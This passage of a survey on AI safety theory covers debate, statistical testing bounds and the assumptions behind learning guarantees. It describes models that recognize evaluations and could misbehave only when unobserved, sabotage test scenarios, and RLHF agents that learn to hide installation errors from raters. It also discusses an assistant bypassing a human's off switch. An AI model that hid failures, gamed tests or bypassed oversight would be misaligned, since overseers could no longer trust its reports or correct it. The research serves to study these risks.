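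The type of equilibrium therefore matters. Earlier prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. In Li's protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for each debater whatever the other does. Neither debater has to adapt to changes in the other's strategy, and one side's honesty no longer depends on the other having learned to play well. This removes the kind of instability in the example, but training still has to find the honest strategy. A debater may settle on persuasive errors if they are easier to produce than correct arguments and its training opponent seldom exposes them.

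Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged in *AI safety via debate* that training could be unsafe even if the final equilibrium was aligned. They had run only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) built on debate would therefore need evidence about what training produces, as well as a theorem about the equilibrium.

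Judges can also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a protocol for checking one model's answer. The protocol's guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out a check incorrectly, and both rates must be supplied for each application. The paper also summarizes experiments in which human and AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The debaters, who were people and language models, did not play perfectly, so the results are some evidence that debate can help without an equilibrium. They are weak evidence about debaters much more capable than their judges, which is the case the theorems are meant to cover.

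## Independent, identically distributed data

A theorem about debate at equilibrium does not establish what training has produced, and developers mostly investigate that by testing. The statistical methods used in testing assume that the test cases and the cases the system meets in use are independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.).

### What a clean test record shows

If a model fails on a fraction p of cases, it passes all N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N. For N = 10,000, that probability is 5% when p is about 0.0003, and lower for any larger p. A developer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. In general, the 95% upper bound after N tests without a failure is about 3/N, because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

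At that rate, 100 million uses would include 30,000 failures. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure. Counting failures also gives them all equal weight, though a single irreversible one could matter more than the rest.

Unlike the generalization bounds for large networks, this bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because the developer fixes the model before drawing the tests. If the developer instead tries 20 versions, each with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, and runs 10,000 fresh tests on each, the chance that at least one version passes all its tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

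The limit also depends on the tests being independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 prompts reworded 100 times each, and the model handles every rewording of a prompt the same way, there are only 100 independent cases and the limit is 3%. The martingale argument that lets researchers count dependent tokens as samples doesn't help, because it covers only new continuations of the same texts.

### When use differs from the test

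Let d be the total-variation distance between the test distribution and the distribution in use, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of situations. The situations in which the model fails form such a set, so

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + d.

With d = 0.05, the limit is 5.03%, or about 5 million failures in 100 million uses. The shift adds more than 160 times as much to this limit as the test's uncertainty does, so more tests of the same kind would barely lower it.

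The failure rate gets that high only if 5% of use consists of situations missing from the tests and the model fails in all of them. If the model failed in only 1% of them, the shift would add just 0.05 percentage points. But developers rarely know d. If every test prompt has some formatting that real users never produce, d is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

A different assumption can give a tighter limit. If no situation is more than C times as common in use as in tests, the failure rate in use is at most C times the failure rate in tests. With C = 10, a failure rate of 0.0003 in tests means a rate of at most 0.003 in use. This assumption requires the tests to include, at least occasionally, everything that happens in use, much as Laidlaw and colleagues require of their base policy.

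### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and lava, and gets its only reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right were both training-compatible goals because they called for the same behaviour on every training level.

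In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A crude policy that only moves or jumps right got it in 55.50%, by running into it on the way. So most of the trained agent's successes were probably accidents. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the difference came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

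To find out what the agent was aiming for, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, but the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different proxies instead of the coin.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The bound with C explains part of this. Levels with randomly placed coins are at most 50 times as common in deployment as in this training, so an agent that fails on 0.1% of training levels fails on at most 5% of deployment levels. The total-variation distance between training and deployment is still about 0.98, so the other bound is almost useless. Neither bound guarantees anything for an agent that fails on 2% of training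 levels.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. Training never included coins in the middle of a level, so C is infinite and neither bound predicts this success. The agents succeeded because of how their networks generalize, which can also lead to behaviour the designers didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and the agents went to the gem 89% of the time. Varying the training levels would have helped only if the designers had thought to vary colour and shape independently.

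Armstrong and colleagues also tested a proprietary method that uses unlabelled images from the new levels to generate two possible reward functions, and a person chooses between them. After further training on the new levels, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. This improvement depends on having samples from the new distribution before the agent is deployed.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

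Even without distribution shift, a test of a few thousand queries can miss failures that appear among billions. The zero-failure bound uses only whether each answer was bad. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a given behaviour. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate this from the probability the model gives each word, even if the model almost never produces the answer.

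Jones and colleagues then extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that the highest values follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that extreme values take under fairly general conditions, so −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. Suppose Q is 10⁻⁸ for n = 100 and 10⁻⁴ for n = 1,000. The size of the exponent halves each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for n = 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for n = 100,000. Sampling one answer to each of 1,000 test queries would very probably show nothing wrong. They fit their line to only the ten highest values in a test, so a forecast depends on which queries the test happened to include.

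In one study, researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used small subsets to forecast the worst query in larger ones. Forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still a factor of about 50.

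The method still assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and adds the assumption about the tail. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but the tail assumption would then have to hold far beyond the range they checked. That assumption could fail if a model misbehaves only in response to a rare cue. If one query in a million contains the cue, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including it, and the highest values among the other queries would not reveal it.

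### Predictions that change the data

A deployed system can also change the distribution it meets. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies models whose predictions influence the data they predict. Suppose a video site predicts how many hours a day its users will watch, and queues that many hours of video. If it queues θ hours, they watch 1 + εθ hours on average. Each month the site retrains on the previous month's data, and its best prediction is that month's average:

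θ(t+1) = 1 + εθ(t).

With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of 0, the next predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they settle at 2. That is a stable point, because users watch 2 hours when the site queues 2 hours. With ε = 1.2, the next predictions are 1, 2.2 and 3.64, and by the tenth month they exceed 24 hours a day, so the formula must break down before then.

The general theorem gives convergence to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model. The constant γ is a lower bound on the loss's curvature in the model's parameters, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters. For the squared loss ½(z − θ)², where z is the number of hours watched, γ and β are both 1, so the threshold is ε = 1. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that convergence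 can fail whenever ε is at least γ/β.

Without curvature in the loss, repeated retraining can fail to settle however weakly the model affects its data. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is θz, and z has mean εθ, with ε > 0. When θ is 1, z is positive on average, so retraining picks −1. Then z is negative on average, so retraining picks 1, and the model alternates forever. A neural network's loss does not generally have the required curvature in its weights, so the theorem does not guarantee that the network will settle under repeated retraining.

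Tests on old data are misleading until retraining reaches a stable point. In the video example, each new prediction exactly matches the previous month's average, so the test shows no average error. With ε = 0.5, the predictions are too low by 0.5 hours in the first month of use, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third. With ε = 1.2, the errors grow from 1.2 to 1.44 to 1.73 hours. Even at the stable point, accurate predictions do not show that the site is good for its users, who would have watched 1 hour if it had queued nothing.

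### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. A model that always recognized tests, and misbehaved only in real use, in 1% of tasks, would pass any number of tests and then misbehave a million times in 100 million uses.

Models recognize tests imperfectly but well above chance. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify alignment tests and often understood their purpose. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models' AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one, was between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models. On an earlier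 benchmark, from 2025, models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

An AUROC of A is possible only if the total-variation distance d is at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), which is 0.53 for A = 0.89. For those two collections of transcripts, the shift bound therefore cannot guarantee a failure rate below 53%. Li and colleagues caution that their real transcripts come from public sources and probably don't match any company's traffic. They also found that how test-like a transcript looked depended on which model wrote it, so the judges may have been partly detecting writing style.

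A model may be able to recognize tests without using that ability, so researchers often look for signs of its use in what models write. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in simulated research jobs at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety work. The table shows how often two of the models mentioned, without prompting, that they might be in a test.

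| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (preview) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

Yet when asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling these scenarios from real use. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar result for six open models. A simple linear measurement of the models' internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. In 2026 Anthropic also reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, not all of it verbalized.

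Souly and colleagues tried to make the tests more realistic by imitating the tools and messages of a real coding assistant. On ordinary coding tasks, most models then did worse than chance at picking out the simulated transcript from a pair, and the best was right 62% of the time. All the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the same tasks come up equally often in tests and in use, because a model that suspects a test whenever it sees such a task will suspect one in both. This is a sound defence of using tests to predict behaviour in use, but companies don't yet give models many of the riskiest tasks.

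The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of not being caught. Such a model would not need to recognize every test, because it could behave well whenever it was in doubt and misbehave only in situations that no test resembles.

### Sampling requirements instead of examples

A test also has to measure the right thing. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose treating the choice of what to measure as another sampling problem. They call this approach Aligned-PAC, after the "probably approximately correct" framework of learning theory. They represent the designers' intentions by a distribution over many proxies, each with its own loss, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one proxy might measure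 how closely it imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in hazardous situations. Better imitation can't make up for failing the collision threshold.

The developer trains on some proxies and then draws new ones to see whether the success carries over. A proxy's violation is the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The misalignment gap is the average squared violation over the whole distribution of proxies, minus the average over the training proxies. With losses and thresholds between 0 and 1, the first theorem says that an estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ, given

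N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² new proxies and k = 1/ε examples per proxy,

both rounded up. The developer also draws N times from the training proxies, so the total is 2Nk examples. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 3,506 new proxies and 70,120 examples.

Half of the permitted error comes from sampling a limited number of proxies and half from measuring each one with few examples. The second half is a bias that averaging over more proxies doesn't remove, because random errors that push a measured loss above the threshold count as violations and errors in the other direction can't offset them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give an estimator whose total number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and prove that no method can do better in general, apart from constant factors.

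Because the violations are squared, a tolerance of 0.1 allows violations larger than 0.1. A model that satisfied every training proxy but exceeded the threshold on all other proxies by 0.3 would have a gap of only 0.09, which might be indistinguishable from zero in the estimate. Lowering ε to 0.01 would require about 350,000 new proxies and 70 million examples with the simple estimator.

Another theorem extends the zero-failure test. The developer draws new proxies, measures the model on each, and accepts it only if it passes on all of them. With 60 proxies and 35 examples each, a model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 10% of proxies passes at most 5% of the time. This needs far less data than estimating the gap, but it doesn't rule out large failures on up to 10% of proxies, which could include the requirements that matter most.

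Both theorems hold for any model, however large, provided the developer fixes it before drawing the new proxies. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many proxies a model must train on to do well on the rest. The theorems also assume that measured losses reflect the model's behaviour in use, so a model that recognizes the evaluation can pass every proxy and still misbehave later.

The decisive assumption is that developers can draw requirements independently from a distribution that represents what they want. Developers can sample ordinary examples from past traffic, but they have no comparable source for requirements. If a team writes 5,000 requirements and holds back a random half, success on that half shows that the model generalizes to requirements of the kind the team wrote. If 1,000 of them are variations on stopping at a stop sign, those 1,000 add little coverage. If nobody thought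 of icy roads, the held-back half won't test them.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate the proxies. A fixed generator with fresh randomness would produce independent draws, but from its own distribution, and it might share blind spots with the model under test. By the same shift bound, if the generator never produces requirements that make up 5% of what people intend, and otherwise represents their intentions accurately, the average squared violation could be up to 0.05 higher over the intended requirements than over the generated ones. A generator that studied the model's failures might find the missing requirements, but its later draws would depend on earlier results, so the theorems would no longer cover them.

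## Markovian, fully observed and resettable environments

Independent tests are easiest to get when every case starts from the same clean state. Many theorems about learning agents make a similar assumption about the environment, along with two others:

- An environment is Markovian if, as in an MDP, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.
- It is fully observed if whoever has to decide or judge sees the whole state.
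- It is resettable if no mistake is permanent, either because the agent can get back to any state from any other (an ergodic environment) or because everything restarts after each episode.

Each assumption can fail while the others hold. A card game is Markovian and restarts with each deal, but no player sees all the cards. A robot that must visit each shelf only once can see where it is and return to any position, but its position alone does not determine whether the next visit is allowed. A car on a cliff road can be Markovian and fully observed, but it cannot return to the road after going over the edge.

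### Raters who see only the log

People who rate an AI agent's work often see only a log or a final answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF learns from such ratings. In the paper's model, a rater forms beliefs about what happened from what is visible, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected return under those beliefs. Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if the rater had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it rewards the agent for how good its work looks to the rater.

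In their example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then install a second package. The driver alone is worth 1, both together are worth 11, and a failed second installation brings the total to −4. The agent can also use a command that keeps error messages out of the log, and hiding a failure lowers the total by a further r. With r = 5, a hidden failure is worth −9.

If the log mentions only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. A rater who gives a hidden failure probability q values this log at 1 − 10q. If q is 0.2, that is −1, which is better than an honest report of failure. Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time:

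| What the agent does | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −1 |
| Installs both, reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs both, hides errors | 1 | 5 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. Hiding looks better than reporting whenever q is below 5/(5 + r), which is 0.5 here. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent makes its work look better by causing the rater to overestimate it more than they would under the best policy.

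A suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose the second installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver, and suppose q is 0.6. A log that mentions only the driver now looks worth −5 to the rater. Trying the second installation and reporting errors is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the log then shows that the agent hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the agent gets a lower true return but the rater underestimates that return less.

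"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if observations are deterministic and RLHF favours a policy that is not truly optimal over one that is, human evaluators must, on average, overestimate the favoured policy's return more than the optimal policy's, underestimate it less, or both. A policy's apparent return minus its true return equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The favoured policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the optimal one, so this difference is larger for the favoured policy, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

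The problem disappears if the rater knows which policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. A more practical fix is to build the rater's limited view into the learning algorithm. In four small tests with a simulated rater, standard RLHF never found the optimal policy, while the modified version found it in three, once by what the researchers call luck.

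The repair is incomplete because the ratings lack some information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the error-hiding command, so comparisons determine only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that puts an enormous value on success with the hiding command fits the data as well as the correct one. Lang and colleagues prove that, without this ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Developers would still have to find out what real raters believe, and people do not form beliefs about every detail of a complicated system.

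### Bypassing a rational human

In the basic off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows everything the robot knows, and a robot then never gains by bypassing a rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops that assumption. In its main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has code written for one version or the other, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

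| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for permission, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages 2, for an overall average of 1 across the four cases. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This averages (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

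If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, the human would approve only the two compatible combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. The paper proves that an assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can pass on everything it has seen.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant always waits. Showing the human the full number raises the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but only if the assistant runs one type of code without asking. If it kept waiting, the average would be 1.17. In another example, letting the assistant send one more kind of message changes its best strategy from always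 waiting to almost never waiting.

By construction, the human benefits when this assistant bypasses the off switch. According to the paper, this is still a concern because the shared payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about, in which case designers might accept a lower payoff in return for more deference. The model assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one round. The effects also occur when the human ignores what the assistant's waiting implies, so they don't depend on sophisticated coordination. The examples show that such cases exist, but the paper doesn't establish how common they are.

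### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose a robot turns left or right at each of two junctions, and its designer wants the two turns to be in different directions. A Markov reward can only score each turn separately, so left–right and right–left together receive the same four rewards as left–left and right–right together. If both acceptable routes get the highest possible total, both unacceptable routes must get it too.

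*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. It proves that, for each kind, some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One such task is to move in any one direction on a grid without ever changing direction. The earlier result that any desired behaviour is optimal under some reward function applies to one behaviour at a time, but these failures come from accepting several behaviours while excluding similar ones.

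Some tasks can be expressed if the reward only has to rank every good route above every bad one, without making the good routes equal. Suppose every route is acceptable except two right turns. No reward makes the three good routes equal without making the bad one equal too. But a reward of 1 for each left turn gives the good routes totals of 2, 1 and 1 and the bad route 0, which satisfies the weaker requirement. The two-directions task can't meet even this requirement, because the rewards of its good routes always add up to the same amount as the rewards of its bad routes.

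Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that, for a known, finite environment, finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both, so a designer who is unsure where the robot will work may have no safe choice of reward. In their random tests on small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, some sets of acceptable policies were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) finds that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks in each of three classes: those with several objectives, those where risk matters, and those that depend on what the agent could have done.

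Designers can avoid the limit by adding history to the state. If the state at the second junction records the first turn, a reward for turning the other way expresses the task. But 20 such turns have over a million possible histories. If the state contains the whole history, no state recurs, and the convergence proof for Q-learning no longer applies. The limit matters less for a chatbot whose reward model reads the whole response than for a robot rewarded one step at a time.

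### Mistakes without a second chance

A machine has two unlabelled buttons. One gives 1 point per press, and the other permanently stops all points. A learner with no other information has an even chance of pressing the wrong button first. Over 1,000 presses, its expected score is 500, while a learner that knew which button was which would score 1,000. No learning algorithm can do better than 500 on average, because a wrong first press can't be undone. If the machine restarted after a wrong press, the learner's expected loss would be only half a point.

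Regret grows in proportion to time unless mistakes are recoverable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every behaviour, and that the proofs of those guarantees assume either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh each episode.

A good regret guarantee can be useless against catastrophe. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, with an error rate that keeps falling towards zero, is learning well by the usual standard. But if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 23,000.

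Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study asymptotic optimality, a much weaker goal than low regret. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is, so an agent stuck in a trap can qualify. They prove that an agent with this guarantee in every computable environment will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent can no longer bring about its own destruction, which for a capable agent would be a large loss of ability. The theorem assumes that the agent cannot approach maximum reward forever in the true environment.

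The proof starts from the fact that past experience never rules out a sudden reward. For anything the agent might try, some computable environment matches its experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. The agent has to try again to keep its guarantee in that environment, even when the attempt is dangerous. If each dangerous attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 460 of them is about 1%.

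Trained systems are not guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment, so the theorem does not predict their destruction, but it does give a reason not to want that guarantee. Cohen and colleagues contrast an agent that has the guarantee with a Bayesian agent that can either take a sure reward of 1/2 per step or test an action that might begin yielding 1 at some unknown time. After a failed test at step 100, the Bayesian agent is about 99% sure that the action will never yield a reward. Another test is then worth at most 0.455, less than the sure 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss something better, but Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable.

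### Asking for help

The agent could avoid all the loss by asking one question of someone who knows what the two buttons do. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the mentor's policy, and no computer can run the agent exactly because it uses a universal prior.

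Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference. In their model, each step's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. They prove that both its total regret compared with the mentor and its rate of asking go to zero over time, under these conditions:

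- The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be optimal.
- Similar situations call for similar actions. If the mentor's action for one situation is used in another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the right action by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless.

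The last condition requires either that an adversary can force only a limited number of mistakes on a good learner of that class, or that the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated. Even a simple rule like "lift parcels below a certain weight by hand" fails the first requirement, because an adversary can always choose a weight closer to the threshold, but it meets the second if no narrow range of weights is too likely.

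Plaut and colleagues prove that, without a learnable class, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The similarity condition also depends on what the agent can observe. If two parcels look the same to a robot but only one contains a lithium battery, the mentor's answer about one may be dangerous for the other.

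*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to MDPs in which actions permanently change the state. The agent transfers knowledge between similar states, and both its regret and the number of questions it asks a mentor grow sublinearly with time, even with infinitely many states and no resets. The guarantee depends on the quality of the mentor, who cannot help much in situations that people understand no better than the agent does.

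Designers who know the environment's layout can use a shield, a program that blocks any action that might lead to a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) shows that a shield can work even when the agent sees only part of the state, because the shield tracks every state the agent might be in. The designers do not need to know any probabilities, and their map may include transitions that never happen. But the guarantee fails if the map omits even one transition that can happen.

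### Sealed episodes

Episodes can also limit an agent's ambitions. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter describe an agent that works with a human operator in a sealed room and maximizes only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode. If taking over a company's servers would bring 1,000 points after the episode ends and answering the operator's question would bring 1 point before then, the agent counts only the 1 point. The power-seeking arguments considered earlier would therefore not apply to its plans for the outside world.

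The decisive assumption is isolation, which means that nothing the agent does outside the room can affect its reward before the episode ends. The proof also assumes that world models in which outside events affect the reward need more memory to run. The agent favours models that need less memory, so it eventually discards these.

Isolation can fail without the developers intending it. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR reported that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had exchanged messages and files despite being meant to run in isolation. These agents were not built like the one in the theorem, so the finding does not contradict it. But if a message to another running agent can bring help before the episode ends, acting outside the box can raise that episode's reward, and the argument for limited ambitions no longer works.

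Persistent memory weakens the reset assumption. Many assistants now keep notes between conversations, and coding agents leave files that later sessions read. Suppose each session has a 1% chance of saving a harmful instruction. If every session starts clean, an instruction saved in one never reaches the next. If the notes persist, the chance that memory holds at least one harmful instruction after 100 sessions is 63%. An agent that cares only about the current session has no reason to plan across sessions, even if it has memory. But training agents on work that spans many sessions rewards such planning, and the agent may then treat the whole series as one episode.

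## Ideal reasoners: logical omniscience, unlimited computation and complete preferences

Cohen and colleagues' Mentee relies on a universal prior, which idealizes the reasoner rather than its environment. Other theorems idealize the reasoner less obviously, by assuming that it knows every logical consequence of its knowledge or can rank any two outcomes.

### Knowing every theorem

An agent is logically omniscient if it is certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from its beliefs. People are not logically omniscient. For example, 2,021 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and about half of the nearby numbers with that property are prime, so someone without time for long division could reasonably give "2,021 is composite" a probability of 50%.

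An agent that obeys the usual axioms of probability must be as sure that 2,021 is composite as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The axioms require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Since 2,021 is 43 × 47, "2,021 is composite" is a theorem of arithmetic, and a theorem follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical uncertainty, such as not knowing how a coin landed, from logical uncertainty, such as not knowing a distant digit of π. Thinking can reduce logical uncertainty without new evidence. Bayes' theorem deals only with empirical uncertainty.

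The robot in the off-switch game is logically omniscient because it calculates exact averages over everything its hypotheses imply. The theorem's inequality holds for any consistent set of probabilities. But a robot with limited computation might estimate the value of deferring at 5.8 and of acting at 6.1 when the true values are 6 and 2, and so it would act. In debate, limited computation created the same kind of uncertainty about whether x was prime.

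### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict a sequence. The method uses every program that would output the data seen so far, and weights each n-bit program by 2^−n. A 10-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one.

If some program generates the sequence exactly, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that this bound barely depends on the programming language. If a 1,000-bit translator converts programs from one language to another, the shortest program in the new language is at most 1,000 bits longer.

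Marcus Hutter extended the idea to agents in 2000 and called the result AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that take actions as input and return observations and rewards. After actions a, it gives a series e of observations and rewards the probability

ξ(e | a) = the sum of 2^−(length of p) over all programs p that return e when given a.

AIXI then picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ.

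Neither Solomonoff's predictor nor AIXI is computable. Calculating ξ requires knowing which programs will eventually return e, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. Running more programs for longer raises a computer's estimate of ξ towards the true value, but the computer can't calculate how large the remaining error is.

AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does better in some computable environment without doing worse in another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this would not reassure a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of our world do better in it than AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent. When two policies first act differently, for each action some environment rewards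 it and punishes the other, so neither policy can beat the other everywhere.

### A prior that experience cannot correct

Leike and Hutter's main result concerns the choice of universal prior. For any computable policy π, such as standing still, they construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like the universal prior ξ while the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They then mix ν with ξ, giving ξ weight ε/(1 + ε). The mixture still gives every computable environment positive probability, so it is also a universal prior.

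Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, scale total values to the same range, and set ε to 0.05. The prior then puts about 95% on ν and 5% on ξ. Suppose standing still is worth 0.06 under ξ. It is also worth 0.06 under the mixture, because ν matches ξ as long as the agent stands still. Moving is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most 0.048 under the mixture. AIXI therefore stands still, even if moving would actually earn the maximum reward.

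More experience doesn't change this, because ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent stands still, and their weights stay at 95% and 5%. The problem is realizable, and AIXI learns to predict correctly what happens when it stands still, but it is mistaken about an action it never takes. Solomonoff's predictor can't get stuck this way because its predictions don't affect which data it sees.

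For any computable policy, one can choose a prior that brings AIXI's value as close as one likes to that policy's. Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which every policy is optimal for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. Programs under this prior begin with random bits that scramble the agent's actions, and since all scramblings are equally likely, the agent expects the same result whatever it does. Leike and Hutter concede that the scrambling construction is unnatural, but researchers have no agreed definition of a natural universal prior that would rule out such priors.

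The usual remedy is more exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that sometimes acted on ξ would move and discover its mistake. However, Cohen and colleagues showed that exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment leads to the agent's destruction or incapacity, because it will eventually try actions it is right to fear.

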